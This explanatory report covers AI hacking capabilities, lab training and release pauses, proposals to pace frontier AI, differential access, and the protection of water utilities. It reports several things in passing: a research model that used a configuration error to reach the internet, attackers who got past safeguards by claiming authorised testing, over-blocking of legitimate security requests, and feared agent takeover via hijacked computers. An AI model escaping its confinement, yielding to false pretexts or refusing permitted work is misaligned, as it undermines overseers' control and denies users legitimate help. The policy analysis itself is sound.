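In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 percent, about 150 fewer. Because the flaws were already public, information about some of them may have been in either model's training data.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Since then it has widened access to the Astra family. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. The Standard's *OpenAI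 reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that in early December OpenAI agreed to offer Astra models in a coding tool owned by SpaceX, with stronger rules on their use.

Blocks of this kind depend on telling an attacker from a defender who asks the same question. The hackers in Taiwan got past a model's safeguards by claiming to be running an authorised test. Strict blocks also stop honest users. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version without weakening protection. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks were mistakes.

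### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training had resumed by 24 October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

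Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November. It postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improve. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) combines the two, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports them separately. The release pause addresses attacks by customers more directly. The training delay is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights from theft.

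Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety work and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Smaller research projects continue during the training delay. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks of lost work sets progress back about as much as 12 weeks would have a year ago.

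Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. The blog accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because Anthropic's share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, had already disclosed a delay to investors. Outside evaluators might settle such doubts. Anthropic has brought in staff from METR and two other organisations and promised them access similar to that of employees, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that their access so far falls short of this.

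### Amodei's and OpenAI's plans for a shared pace

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed three steps to deal with this. Each company would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on their pace, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wants developers to keep training models but improve them more slowly. He links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that shares this goal.

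Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law, so the second step would need an exemption from the US government, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. The law could also cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or block training and release above set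 levels until safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers blocking because it gives companies a reason to build the safeguards. The law would act before a model causes harm, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act gives the government power mainly after an incident.

OpenAI published its own plan on the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company wants to limit how far AI may surpass people, and developers could raise the limits as safety methods improve. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Perplexity would also be a poor guide for protecting infrastructure, because two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in hacking skill if one had more training in it. OpenAI doesn't explain who would enforce the limits.

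Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it of this in 2025, and a draft bill that the company had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas this debate is public and voters are wary of the industry. Anthropic may be motivated by both safety and self-interest, so it makes sense to judge each proposal by what it would require.

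### The government's refusal and the September accord

Both plans need a government willing to act. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and does not address the pace of their work. A law may have better prospects after the November elections, which CyberScoop describes as partly a voter backlash against AI. In early December Amodei's and OpenAI's plans were still proposals.

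### Why defenders might need the time

AI is finding flaws much faster than plants can fix them. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and Amodei considers that number typical of what AI is finding across the industry. Anthropic's own engineers can fix its systems, but a water utility has to wait for the maker of its controllers to write a fix.

Suppose AI tools find 30 flaws a month in the products a utility uses, and its staff can install 10 fixes a month. The backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year. If the tools found 15 flaws a month, it would reach 60. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that slowing releases over several years would help more than a short pause, because existing models would keep finding flaws during a pause.

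Some products may end up with few flaws left to find. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler bugs, although Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the rate at which Mozilla found them. Old pump controllers are rarely searched for bugs this thoroughly.

A second argument for slowing releases is that the people at risk, such as a family whose water stops after an attack, had no part in the decision to release the model that helped the attacker. Amodei says society must have a say in how people use AI, and needs time to deliberate. The family didn't choose the utility's default password either, so the same argument also supports stricter rules for utilities.

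Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's in July, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. This is his own judgement, and his company sells AI security products. If he is right, a two-year project to isolate plants, started in September, would be a quarter to half finished when this happened.

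### What a delay is worth to a plant

Attackers can use a free model if it is nearly as good as the best one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI puts the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months. A developer that keeps its strongest model from attackers therefore gives defenders about four months before attackers can get a similar one, even if it restricts its own model for years.

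If a plant needs 24 months to build isolation, four months is a sixth of that time and seven months is 29 percent. Amodei hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two", which would be half to all of the time needed. He wants that time mainly for making AI models safer, but plants could use it too.

The 24-month figure is an assumption, though a national programme could easily take that long. If 1,000 teams spent two weeks at each system, they would need 100 weeks to cover America's roughly 50,000 community water systems. In four months they could reach about 8,700. Starting with the few thousand large systems that supply most Americans could protect far more than a sixth of the population in that time, though each of those would probably take longer than two weeks.

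The value of a delay also depends on who slows down. In the table, the leading developer could finish a new model in month 0, when work on the plant begins, and open-weight developers would match it independently four months later.

| What developers do | Defenders get the ability | Attackers get it | Defenders' head start | Share of a 24-month project done before attackers get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
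| Release to everyone at once | Month 0 | Month 0 | None | None |
| Leader gives it to defenders first | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months | One sixth |
| Leader pauses training for six weeks, then gives it to defenders first | Month 1.4 | Month 4 | 2.6 months | One sixth |
| All developers slow by a year, then defenders first | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months | Two thirds |
| All developers slow by two years, then defenders first | Month 24 | Month 28 | 4 months | All |

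If only the leading developer pauses, plants gain no time, and defenders have the new model to themselves for a shorter period. Anthropic's delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents a theft, since a model stolen in month 0 would eliminate the defenders' entire head start.

Repeated waits would delay development much more than a single pause. A company that produces a much stronger model every four months makes six in two years. Waiting 60 to 90 days after each would add 12 to 18 months in total, close to Amodei's extra year or two. This is an upper limit, because staff would keep working with older models during each wait.

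### If rivals and open-weight developers carry on

Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Under the table's assumptions, a slowdown by US companies alone gives plants no extra time, because attackers can still download an equally capable model in month 4.

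The usual reply is that followers depend on the leader. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says rivals do this with Claude without permission. If the leader slowed down, these developers would soon have less to copy. The blogger thezvi adds that the US has other ways to restrain China, such as limits on chip exports, and doubts that Chinese companies would advance far on their own after catching up. The main uncertainty about slowing down without China is whether they could, and nobody has tested it.

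### If defenders lose their tools

Blocking a model's hacking features also affects people who look for weaknesses in order to fix them. A security consultant testing a utility's gateway may need to write the same attack code as a criminal. If the criminal can use an open-weight model without blocks and the consultant cannot get vetted access, the restriction helps the criminal.

Differential access is meant to solve this problem. Its proponents want developers to shape access to AI hacking tools so that defenders gain more than attackers. They would choose among three approaches according to a model's abilities and the user's skill and importance:

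- **Promote access** suits lower-risk tools. Developers release them widely and encourage defenders to use them, for example by paying start-ups to build products that find badly configured equipment in power or water networks.
- **Manage access** suits medium-risk tools. Developers check who the users are, control which features they can use and monitor their work. Security researchers and software suppliers would come first, because a flaw that they fix protects many customers.
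- **Deny by default** is for tools that would give almost anyone the offensive abilities of a state. Only a few organisations could use them, and one of them, perhaps a government body, could carry out test attacks on behalf of plants.

The last approach might suit a small water utility best, since its staff would receive a list of weaknesses without having to run the model. Anthropic's code-scanning product works in a similar way. Someone would still have to fix the weaknesses, so Summer Craze Fowler's objection that model access won't help operators without staff applies here too. IANS does recommend one modest use of AI for small teams, which is to sort known flaws by urgency so that a team of two knows which to fix first.

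Defenders would also have to start using their tools before open-weight models caught up.

### What a delay costs, and what it cannot fix

Slowing releases also delays medical and scientific benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. He responds that progress would still seem fast and that a serious accident could do more harm than the delay, but he doesn't estimate the harm from either. Blocking hacking requests delays far fewer benefits than postponing a whole model, because doctors and scientists can still use its other features.

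For water utilities, the strongest objection is that slowing model releases would not have stopped the attacks on Aliquippa or Minnesota, where default passwords were enough. Slower releases might still limit the damage an amateur could do once inside.

Those two attacks also suggest that utilities may not use extra time well. US agencies warned about exposed controllers and default passwords after the first attack, but attackers still found both in Minnesota 32 months later, a longer gap than the 24 months in the example above. Utilities therefore need money, staff and perhaps a legal duty to make use of a head start. Changing a password or taking a controller off the internet takes a few hours, so a utility with these problems can fix them well within four months.

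### RAND's case for preparing instead

Two 2026 RAND papers recommend that the US prepare for trouble however fast AI advances. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry about an all-out race between countries towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. They propose making the AI industry and its suppliers harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter hostile military AI. They do not want to restrict progress towards AGI.

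Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent AI accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Electricity grids and water networks already fit that description, and AI agents that act quickly and unpredictably would make failures in these systems harder to understand in time. Jackson therefore wants companies and governments to judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents and attacks.

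A country that delays adopting advanced AI might come out ahead, as a hypothetical example shows. One country adopts it immediately, gains $100 billion a year and loses $40 billion of that to accidents and attacks. Another spends a year preparing, then gains the same $100 billion a year but loses only $10 billion of it. After three years both have a net gain of $180 billion, and from then on the second country is ahead.

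That year of preparation delays the use of AI, not its development, and the second country did not need anyone else's agreement. A utility that prepares to work in isolation doesn't need it either. But preparation takes time, so a country that expects to need 24 months has reason to want a slower pace as well. Preparation limits the damage even if the slowdown never comes, so utilities do not need to wait for an agreement between AI companies before they start.
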